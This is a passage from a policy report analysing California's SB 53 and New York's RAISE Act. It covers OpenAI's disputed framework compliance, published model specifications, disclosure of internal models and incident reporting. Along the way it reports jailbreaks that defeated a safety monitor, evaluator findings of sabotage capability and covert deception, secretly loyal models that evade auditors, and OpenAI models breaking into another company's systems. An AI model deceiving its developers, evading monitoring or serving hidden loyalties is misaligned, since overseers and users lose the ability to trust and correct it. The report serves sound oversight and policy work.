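Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. Encode was one of SB 53's sponsors, so Calvin knew what its supporters hoped it would do, but he was not neutral. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also concluded that the wording was clear.

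The text better supports the critics' reading, because the condition about autonomy appears only in the description of the risk. OpenAI's reading still has some basis, since the risk is the reason for the safeguard and it is natural to interpret a rule by its purpose.

OpenAI's position is weaker on the evidence. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, although it acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies. The card includes some evidence of autonomy. OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the problems in an outside company's test of planning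 and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

The good-faith exception might not have protected OpenAI in court. It covers misleading statements, but the main allegation was that the company had failed to comply with its framework, and neither law has a good-faith exception for that. A court would have had to decide what the table meant.

As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on the alleged violation. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan's follow-up in July mentioned no ruling or penalty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which picks its own plan, can change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

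### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. It omits the disputed clause and instead commits the company to "appropriate safety mitigations", tailored to a model's capability and deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

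The new Frontier Governance Framework does improve on the older Preparedness Framework in some ways. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework uses the law's much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. It also covers harmful manipulation, partly because it has to satisfy the EU's code of practice.

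But OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has a general framework for the law and a more specific policy of its own, the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework today, it could argue that it had not broken its legally binding framework. Falsely claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework would still be risky, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything OpenAI tells people about managing catastrophic risk.

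The separation mattered within two months. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that Johnston thought the models had now clearly shown long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

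Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One way to reach the Critical level is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review.

The Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same definition of Critical for its third tier of cyber risk, but drops the instruction to halt development. OpenAI may continue if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In August the company did pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. It was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber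 Threshold* (2026).

### How these documents differ from a safety case

A safety case has to argue for a conclusion about a particular system. A framework is a general plan that may never mention a specific model. A transparency report does concern a specific model, but the developer only has to summarise what it did and found, and can comply without claiming that the model is safe.

GPT-5.3-Codex makes the difference concrete. For its cyber risks, an invented summary as short as this one might satisfy both laws:

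> We tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It passed our thresholds on all three tests, so we treat it as High capability. Two outside companies and two government institutes also tested it. We trained it to refuse harmful requests, we monitor its use, and we restrict accounts that misuse it.

The passage covers the assessments, the results, the third parties and the other steps. No one has yet tested whether an attorney general would accept such a brief passage.

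A safety case for the same model would start from a claim that could be false, such as that using GPT-5.3-Codex inside OpenAI and releasing it to customers will not lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. It would then have to support at least two further claims, and the evidence in the system card shows how hard that would be.

- **Outsiders cannot get enough dangerous help from the model.** Testers hired to attack the safeguards found six "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeated a key monitor on every test request, in 1,375 hours of work. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. The argument therefore has to rely on catching people after they get through. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 78% of the prompts it should have flagged and 89% of the responses.
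- **The model will not carry out an attack of its own accord.** One could argue that it is unable to, that it has no tendency to, or that someone would stop it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to, and warned that such gains may weaken arguments based on inability. It found a low but non-zero rate of covert deception. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for a full report on the safeguards.

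OpenAI's system card is far more informative than the invented summary. Its part on misuse by outsiders comes close to a published safety case, because OpenAI argues there that the safeguards are sufficient and lists the remaining risks. OpenAI describes that part as a public summary of a longer internal report.

The card gives evidence about the model acting by itself but no comparable argument, because OpenAI held that its framework did not require one. The Midas Project complained about this same gap. To make a safety case covering internal use, OpenAI would have needed either the safeguards or good evidence that the model lacked the autonomy to do serious harm.

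California's law could still enforce something like a safety case if a company promised one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, so failing to write the justification would violate the law. But OpenAI has not promised to publish it in full, and it could drop the commitment by revising the framework and publishing the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

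## Publishing the rules a model is trained to follow

A large developer can comply with both laws without publishing how it wants its models to behave. Companies that do publish this put it in a model specification, which covers matters such as whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict and what it should refuse to do. In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo asked for these specifications to be published, and in 2025 the AI Futures Project asked for the system prompt as well.

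### What a specification contains

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a September 2025 revision that put "root" rules at the top. Nobody can override these rules in a conversation. Instructions from the system, the developer and the user come next, followed by guidelines on matters such as tone.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives examples of how the model should handle requests. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse because the safety rule outranks the request. If a user asks to be roasted, the model should generally go along because the request outranks a default against abuse. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one, and lecturing the user on the ethics of tobacco would violate the Spec. Because the rule is public, people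 who would prefer the lecture can dispute it with OpenAI.

Three other documents are easy to confuse with a specification.

| Document | What it covers | Do the two laws require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | How the model should behave | No |
| System prompt | Instructions for the model in a particular product, including details such as which tools it has | No |
| Usage policy | What people may do with the model | Only general restrictions on use |
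| Safety framework | How the company assesses and manages severe risks | Yes, for large frontier developers |

A model receives its system prompt every time it is used, but may never receive its specification after training. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Chan adds that companies usually write specifications for human readers.

### The nearest items in the two laws

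AGORA's text of SB 53 does not list a specification among the ten matters in the framework or the contents of the transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the New York law gives the same basic list for the report. The closest items are the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which both concern what people do with the model. A company could write that its model is for coding and office work and that customers may not use it to build weapons, without telling readers whether the model would favour the company's products or slant its answers about a politician.

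A framework might reveal a little more, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one way to reduce catastrophic risk. But the framework does not have to cover behaviour unrelated to catastrophe.

A model with a hidden loyalty might not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. If it quietly tilted its advice towards the chief executive's interests, no single incident would cause mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A violent coup could kill more than 50 people and still fall outside the definition, because a model acting on the chief executive's orders would have human oversight and would not have escaped its developer's control. A lawyer might argue that the model had escaped its users' control, which the definition also covers. If that argument failed, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not stop a company from lying about whom its model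 serves.

### Whether a model could secretly serve a few people

The AI 2027 authors worry about whom AI models are loyal to, because an AI that does most of the work in a company or government could replace the people whose cooperation a leader now needs. A company could instruct its models to protect the chief executive's position, or a president could demand a similar instruction. The AI Futures Project therefore wants outsiders to search the specification and system prompt for weaknesses that would help someone stage a coup (a form of "red-teaming"). It also wants companies to log and monitor everything the chief executive or the president asks the models.

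There is decent evidence that a model could have such a loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. It reports that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties evade auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs. It also describes a publicly deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

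It is much less clear that anyone would write the loyalty into the specification. The same paper distinguishes loyalties documented in a specification, which public scrutiny might deal with, from secret ones designed to avoid scrutiny. The same difficulty appears in the AI Futures Project's own fictional scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, in which the head of OpenBrain considers giving the company's AIs secret loyalties. He lacks the expertise and does not dare ask his engineers, but an AI now does most of the research. He has an unmonitored version of it that never refuses a request, so he would not need to put anything in the specification.

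Publication would still make the simplest method harder. OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed text to its Spec and anyone at the company can propose changes. If these people work from the public version, a loyalty clause has to go into a second document or directly into the training data, and an employee who finds it will know it contradicts the published version. This protection weakens as AIs take over the training from humans, which is when the authors think a coup would become feasible.

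An article from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, and that the National Security Agency and other bodies can test for this. Officials would presumably be less keen to look for a model loyal to the president. Public disclosure would add the most in that case, but that is also where officials could most easily cite national security as a reason for secrecy.

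### Telling a fault from a design choice

Ball and Kokotajlo argued in their article for the Foundation for American Innovation that once users can tell which behaviour is unintended, researchers can collect examples of it and use them to study misalignment.

A specification is more useful for judging subtle behaviour than obvious misbehaviour, and it helps people find out whether the company is in control of its model. If a model does something its specification forbids, the training has failed in some way, even if the behaviour looks harmless. People can judge whether behaviour is good without a specification. When xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025, after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, people could object without looking up what xAI had intended.

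Every model departs from its specification to some extent. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. It says its models fall short because training may lag behind a new version, teach something inconsistent with it, or miss rare situations. A model can also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that current models do not yet fully reflect the latest version, from October 2026. An outsider who notices a discrepancy therefore can't tell whether it is an ordinary delay or something worse.

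Chan proposes that companies report how well each model follows its specification, with test results for every listed behaviour and an account of serious violations. He notes that the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex covers destructive actions but has no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. OpenAI has since published a set of tests meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible with few examples. Chan concedes that the scores may be hard to interpret, since nobody knows whether the difference between 95% and 98% adherence matters.

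### Whether outsiders would find dangerous clauses

Ball and Kokotajlo compared publishing a specification to publishing software code, which tends to make the code more secure because more people look for flaws. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in OpenAI's October 2026 specification five days after its release, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and gave little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

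This shows that outsiders can improve a specification, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a clause meant to help someone seize power, because a company would have little reason to publish one. Reviewers also can't examine rules that a company leaves out, and OpenAI says the Spec does not include every internal policy distinction.

A published promise can still be useful when it is specific. OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also says it does not intend to optimise responses for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. These statements are close to a promise of no hidden loyalties, although the first does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

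### What companies publish voluntarily

OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and posts dated versions, at least five of them between September 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the latest version around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, so that models can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

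Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the document in training to generate data and rank the model's responses. That makes it better evidence of what the model learned from than a description written mainly for people, though outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's account of how it is used.

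Claude's constitution became public partly by accident. Late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the company had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic published the full constitution some weeks later. In the meantime, customers were using a model trained on an unpublished document, and neither state's law would have required Anthropic to publish it.

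Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to "mainline, general-access Claude models", and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. This is a serious gap for anyone who expects advanced AI soon, because a company could train the models that do its own research to follow different rules.

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft forbids models from helping with cyberattacks, evading oversight or resisting shutdown, and users cannot override these limits. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that Microsoft planned six weeks of public consultation and would use the revised code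 to guide development from 2027. For now, the draft describes Microsoft's plans and contains little about the models people already use.

Before Microsoft's draft, Chan counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published specifications. That leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon. Google DeepMind once published rules for an experimental chatbot, Sparrow, but Chan could not tell whether those rules still apply to its models.

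Under the EU's code of practice, developers already submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office. A state duty to publish them would therefore add little paperwork for companies that do this. The main change would be that the public could read them too.

### What a legal duty would need to include

A duty to publish these rules would have to cover models used inside the company, so it could not be triggered by a model's release, as the transparency report is. SB 53's framework provision already refers to using a model "extensively internally", and the duty could use the same phrase. A company could publish one specification for most of its models and a notice of how its specialised or internal models differ, including any version trained never to refuse.

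The law would also have to require companies to write a specification. If they only had to publish one they already had, a company could avoid publishing its rules by scattering them across internal guidelines. At a minimum, the specification should state whose instructions take priority, what the model must never do, and whether the company has trained it to favour any person, company or government.

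Each transparency report would then identify the version of the specification that the company trained the model to follow, and list known departures from it. Old versions would stay online so that outsiders could compare them. System prompts change more often, so a company would need to publish its own products' prompts whenever it changed them. The prompts its customers write are a harder problem. Chan thinks publishing the intentions of these downstream companies could sometimes be more useful, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers.

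The existing grounds for redaction are too broad for this purpose, because a company could claim that its whole specification is a trade secret. That claim would look weak now that OpenAI and Anthropic publish their specifications, and Anthropic's licence lets anyone copy the text. A company would have better reasons to withhold the exact point at which a chemistry question becomes dangerous, or details that would help an attacker get past a safeguard. It should not be allowed to redact clauses about whom the model obeys or favours, although a state would probably struggle to obtain those clauses for a classified government model.

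Finally, the law should require companies to describe their intentions honestly, but it should not treat every departure by the model as a violation. If large developers had to comply with their specifications as they do with their safety frameworks, OpenAI would have been in breach the day it published its October version. Companies would respond by writing vaguer rules, which Chan fears public pressure alone could cause. Legislators could instead extend the ban on misleading statements to cover the specification. A company that secretly trained its model to favour the chief executive would then be breaking the law, and an employee who knew about it could report it as a violation.

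## Disclosing models used only inside the company

Neither state's law requires an AI company to publish anything about a particular model that it uses only internally, even if it keeps the model from customers indefinitely and uses it to build the next one. The company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model outside the company. Until then, the states receive confidential summaries of the risks, and everyone else can see only the company's general safety framework.

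### When a company has deployed a model

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, alter or copy the model or combine it with other software, and New York's definition is the same. Employees are not third parties, so any number of them could use the model, or run thousands of copies of it on experiments, without the company having to publish a report.

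Neither law treats it as deployment when a company gives a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so contractors can help train the model and testing groups can examine it before any report is due. Without this exception, companies would have to publish their reports before outside testers had finished, and would probably invite fewer of them. But a company might stretch the word "developing" to cover a long private trial in which selected customers give feedback.

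Otherwise, making the model available to even one customer requires a transparency report, so a preview for a few trusted businesses does too. On a plain reading, supplying the model to a government agency also requires a report, although the company could redact it on national security grounds. It is unclear whether a parent or sister company counts as a third party.

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model for eight months to write research code, generate training data and grade its successor's answers. It then releases the successor and retires the older model. The older model never needs a transparency report. The successor's report has to cover the successor's risks, but it can leave out the older model, even if that model could have passed on a flaw.

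The most powerful models may never reach customers. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release the strongest models, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

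A company may be right to withhold a model from customers if it is worried about the model. But the laws require a public report only when a model is released, so the company wouldn't have to publish one. The public would then know less about the models that most worry their developers than about released models.

### What the states receive

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could decide that a trial by a few hundred researchers does not qualify. The framework is public, but the company sends the results of its assessments to the state in confidence.

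In California, a large developer must send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to OES in writing. OES does not have to approve the schedule.

The filing rule requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not specify what an assessment must cover or how often the company must do one, so the company's own framework sets those obligations. A vague framework will tend to produce thin summaries. The legal definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out the automation of AI research, so a summary could be complete without mentioning that a model had doubled the speed of the company's research.

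OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The statute requires OES to review developers' incident reports, but not these summaries. It authorises OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not list the summaries among the documents they may pass on. An alarming summary might therefore go no further than the few officials who can read it. Because OES is part of the governor's administration, one of those officials could presumably still raise the alarm, but the statute provides no procedure for doing so.

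New York's version, in the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, is similar but gives the state somewhat more control.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | OES | The DFS office |
| Usual schedule | Every three months | Every three months |
| Different schedule | The developer chooses one and informs OES | The developer requests one and the office must agree |
| Sharing the summaries with other officials | No express provision | The office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
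| Annual report by the recipient | Incidents only, from 2027 | Incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, from 2028 |

New York's office is instructed to look beyond incidents, so it could use its annual report to warn the governor and legislative leaders about a trend in internal models, as long as the report did not compromise trade secrets or security. California's OES has no equivalent instruction.

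The New York text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the state's freedom of information law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. California's statute links the duty and the exemption correctly, so New York probably introduced the error when it adapted the text. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently meant it, but someone requesting the reports could argue that it doesn't cover them.

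New York's office could also use its rulemaking power to specify what a summary must contain. The statute, as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, extends that power to "additional reporting or publication requirements". Requiring companies to publish the summaries would be harder, because the companies would argue that the legislature had already chosen to keep them confidential.

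### How the assessments became confidential

A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made this information public. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis from that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill would have required large developers to post on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Each developer would set its own schedule, specified in days, and could redact the assessments on much the same grounds as the final law allows for other documents. In a press release from the same month, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented the publication of redacted risk evaluations as one of the bill's main features and called the bill a work in progress.

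The amendments of 5 September 2025 replaced publication with the confidential summaries. In its analysis six days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee still thought the summaries particularly important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment and the transparency reports cover only released models. It quoted the governor's working group's observation that policies on internal deployment are common for high-risk emerging technologies.

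The analysis contains no comment on this change from the bill's three sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action). The AI Futures Project appears in the list of supporters, which suggests that it preferred the weaker bill to none. But the committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the previous week.

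Anthropic supported the amended bill. Its letter listed the confidential summaries among requirements that Anthropic said would formalise what many frontier companies already did.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected to California's requirement, calling quarterly filing unnecessary. They warned that OES would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, and that without "ironclad safeguards" the requirement could make people less safe.

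The groups backed this up with a passage from the working group's report that only partly supports them. The working group urged care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", but in the sentence before, it said that developers could make general details about risks public without undermining security. A short summary can leave out the specific details, and by the working group's reasoning, so could a redacted public version.

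How much the public lost is hard to judge. Under the July version, a company could have chosen a slow schedule and blacked out most of each assessment as a trade secret. But outsiders would still have seen that an assessment existed, when the company made it and roughly how much was blacked out.

### A dangerous capability found six months before release

Suppose both laws are in force and a large developer files its summaries on the last day of each quarter. On 1 February 2027, its testers find that a new model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. The company decides it can manage the risk internally and uses the model for AI research. It releases the model on 1 August.

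| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the states learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Testers find the capability | Nothing | Nothing |
| 31 March | The company files its first summary | The gist of any assessment of risk from internal use | Nothing |
| 30 June | The company files its second summary | The gist of any newer assessment | Nothing |
| 1 August | The company releases the model | The contents of the transparency report | A summary of the risk assessments and their results |

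The states wait 58 days and the public waits 181 days. If the testers had found the capability on 1 April, just after a filing, the states would have waited 90 days.

Even then, the states might not learn much. The company could conclude that its monitoring kept the risk from internal use low, and say so in the summary without describing what the model could do. It would not have to give the date of the discovery in the August report or explain how it had used the model in the meantime, so a reader could easily assume that the capability was new.

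If a model broke into someone's network, the much shorter incident deadlines might apply, but the capability alone is not an incident. An employee could also report the danger. Otherwise, the company can comply with both laws and tell the public nothing until August.

The delay is more serious when AI is improving quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the length of task that the best models can complete will grow by a factor of:

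- 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between one quarterly filing and the next;
- 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, during the six months before release;
- 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year.

METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the model in the example could do that in February, the company's newest model might manage 86-hour tasks, or about two working weeks, by August, when outsiders would only be starting to examine the February model.

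This is an extrapolation, and a model that can complete tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous. Still, it suggests that quarterly filing is tolerable at the present pace if someone competent reads the summaries promptly. Waiting until release to disclose a model is much worse, because the wait could last indefinitely.

Under Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal, the public would have learned about the capability in February, assuming the company's safety plan listed it. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, a company with a 90-day schedule would have published a redacted assessment by early May. In this example, California's legislature gave up about three months of public warning, or all of it if the company never releases the model.

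### The case for confidentiality

An honest assessment of an unreleased model explains how the model might cause a catastrophe and what the company is doing to prevent it. Thieves could use the assessment to choose which company to rob and anticipate its defences, and the model itself might use it too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that details of safeguards could help adversaries and misaligned models evade them.

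Confidential reports may also be more candid. A company that expects journalists to quote its report has a reason to remove anything embarrassing, or to skip tests whose results it would have to publish. SB 53 adds to the incentive to skip tests, because a company only has to summarise the assessments it has made. Public reports could also lead rivals to hurry if they reveal that a company has moved much of its computing power into automated research.

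These are good reasons to withhold details, but weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a company has a model far better at cyberattacks than anything on the market. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a significant leap in the model's cyber capabilities, along with detailed test results. A company with less flattering news might not have done the same.

Confidential reporting also works best when the recipient can act on what it learns. Bank supervision depends on similar secrecy, but bank examiners can inspect a bank's books and order it to change its practices. SB 53 gives OES confidential reports but no comparable powers. New York's office is better placed because it can write rules requiring more information and its parent department already supervises banks.

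### What companies could report about internal models

The laws do not specify what a summary should contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap with a list intended for both public documents and the confidential filings. They include any model that a company uses for "privileged" work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining its core systems, even if customers can use the same model. This is sensible because a model can do things inside the company that no customer would let it do, such as altering the training of its successor.

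Their proposed disclosures fall into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; differences from public models; share of computing power that goes to internal models | Outsiders can judge the pace of internal progress | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks the models perform; how long they work unsupervised; share of changes to training that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how much damage an internal accident might do | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
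| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the monitoring; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers can find them too |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see whether a few insiders control the strongest models | Companies may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

Companies can address most of these drawbacks by giving the public a general account and sending the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted evaluators. They could also delay releasing some facts and replace exact computing figures with broad indicators. Charnock and colleagues accept that these measures cannot remove every drawback, since a regulator may still dislike what a company discloses.

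Recognising that companies may resist the full list, they choose four items to start with:

1. which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
2. broadly how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
3. what safety measures it applies to internal models;
4. what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

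The second item would give outsiders much of the information Kokotajlo wants them to have about unreleased models. The fourth is an easy way to measure whether people still supervise the research. A legislator could easily understand a fall from 90% to 20% in a year. Readers would need the accompanying explanation of methods to interpret the figure, because an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day is barely reviewing them. The shortlist leaves out test scores and computing power, which would show the pace of progress more directly, but companies would lose more by revealing them.

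The paper recommends a report every 90 days or whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. A change that invalidates the company's previous safety case could trigger a report. If little has changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its last report to limit the burden. In the example above, the February discovery would probably require a report at once. But the company itself would have to judge the change significant, and it might rush the report if such changes were frequent.

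The paper also favours a regular report over an extra section in each system card, because such a section would miss internal work unconnected to the released model. Readers could not tell from either format whether the contents are true. The paper suggests that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, because the main penalty is small and few people would see a confidential record.

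### Reporting on the automation of AI research

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, published a report on research automation. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The think tank found empirical evidence of progress towards full automation, but the effect on the speed of AI progress was much less certain.

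It wants companies to share information of five kinds:

- general measures of AI capability and what drives it;
- models' skill at AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments;
- each company's own use of AI in research, including how often people intervene and how far internal models are ahead of public ones;
- how the company manages the risks, and any incidents;
- the specification its models are trained to follow.

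Companies now disclose most of the first three kinds in a limited way or not at all. The Institute for Progress still opposes making disclosure of them compulsory. It wants employees and industry bodies to press for voluntary publication, and wants legal duties to cover only risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and specifications. It considers the commercial and geopolitical objections to publication manageable, partly because the leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general science. It also points out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020.

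A voluntary approach avoids writing measures into law that may soon be out of date. But companies have become more secretive since 2020 because they have more to lose, and a request from their employees does not change that. Figures on each company's own research would be the most useful if timelines are short, but a company racing its rivals has the strongest reason to withhold them. If disclosure stays voluntary, outsiders will probably hear mainly from companies with little to hide.

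Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, prefers compulsory but confidential reporting. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that developers file quarterly reports with the federal government on the automation of AI research. The reports would use measures that an auditor could check, and would describe how far humans still oversee the work. A company would report any material change within four business days, the same deadline listed American companies generally have for telling investors about major events.

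With that rule, federal officials would have heard within a week about a sudden jump in research automation, instead of waiting until the end of the quarter. The public would still have heard nothing, which is not what the AI 2027 authors want. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. They also asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally.

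The group returned to the subject in October with a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) writes that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing models. The timing was useful because a federal task force under Jay Clayton was then shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

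Members of Congress have also proposed reporting duties. According to the Institute for Progress, the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is essentially the states' approach with a federal recipient, and it would have the same weakness if the definition of catastrophic risk left out research automation.

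The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. But the bill adds the condition "when unprompted". Companies usually automate research by telling their models to do it, so a developer could argue that even a model doing most of the company's research does not have to be reported.

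## Reporting a critical safety incident

Both laws require every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but only large developers face a penalty for not reporting. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. Both states use the same definition of an incident, and most of it covers only events that have already hurt someone.

### Which events count

The same four categories appear in AGORA's text of SB 53 and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). A developer must report:

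1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to or copying of them, if someone is killed or physically injured as a result;
2. harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk becomes reality;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if this kills or physically injures someone;
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

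Stolen weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if someone is hurt, though one minor injury is enough. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to reach the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This is the only category that can cover purely financial losses.

Neither law defines "loss of control". If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the company could argue that its model had behaved badly but had remained under control. A catastrophic risk also has to be "foreseeable", so a company might argue that a disaster nobody expected did not result from a catastrophic risk. I doubt a court would accept that argument after a mass-casualty event, but the company would decide whether to report long before any court ruled.

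Deception is the only category that requires no harm, which makes it the most useful one for early warning. The model must deceive its developer, not just a customer or an outside tester. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does. In both states' enacted laws, this risk condition applies only to deception. Wiley's summary of the New York law placed it in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the two states' definitions do not differ.

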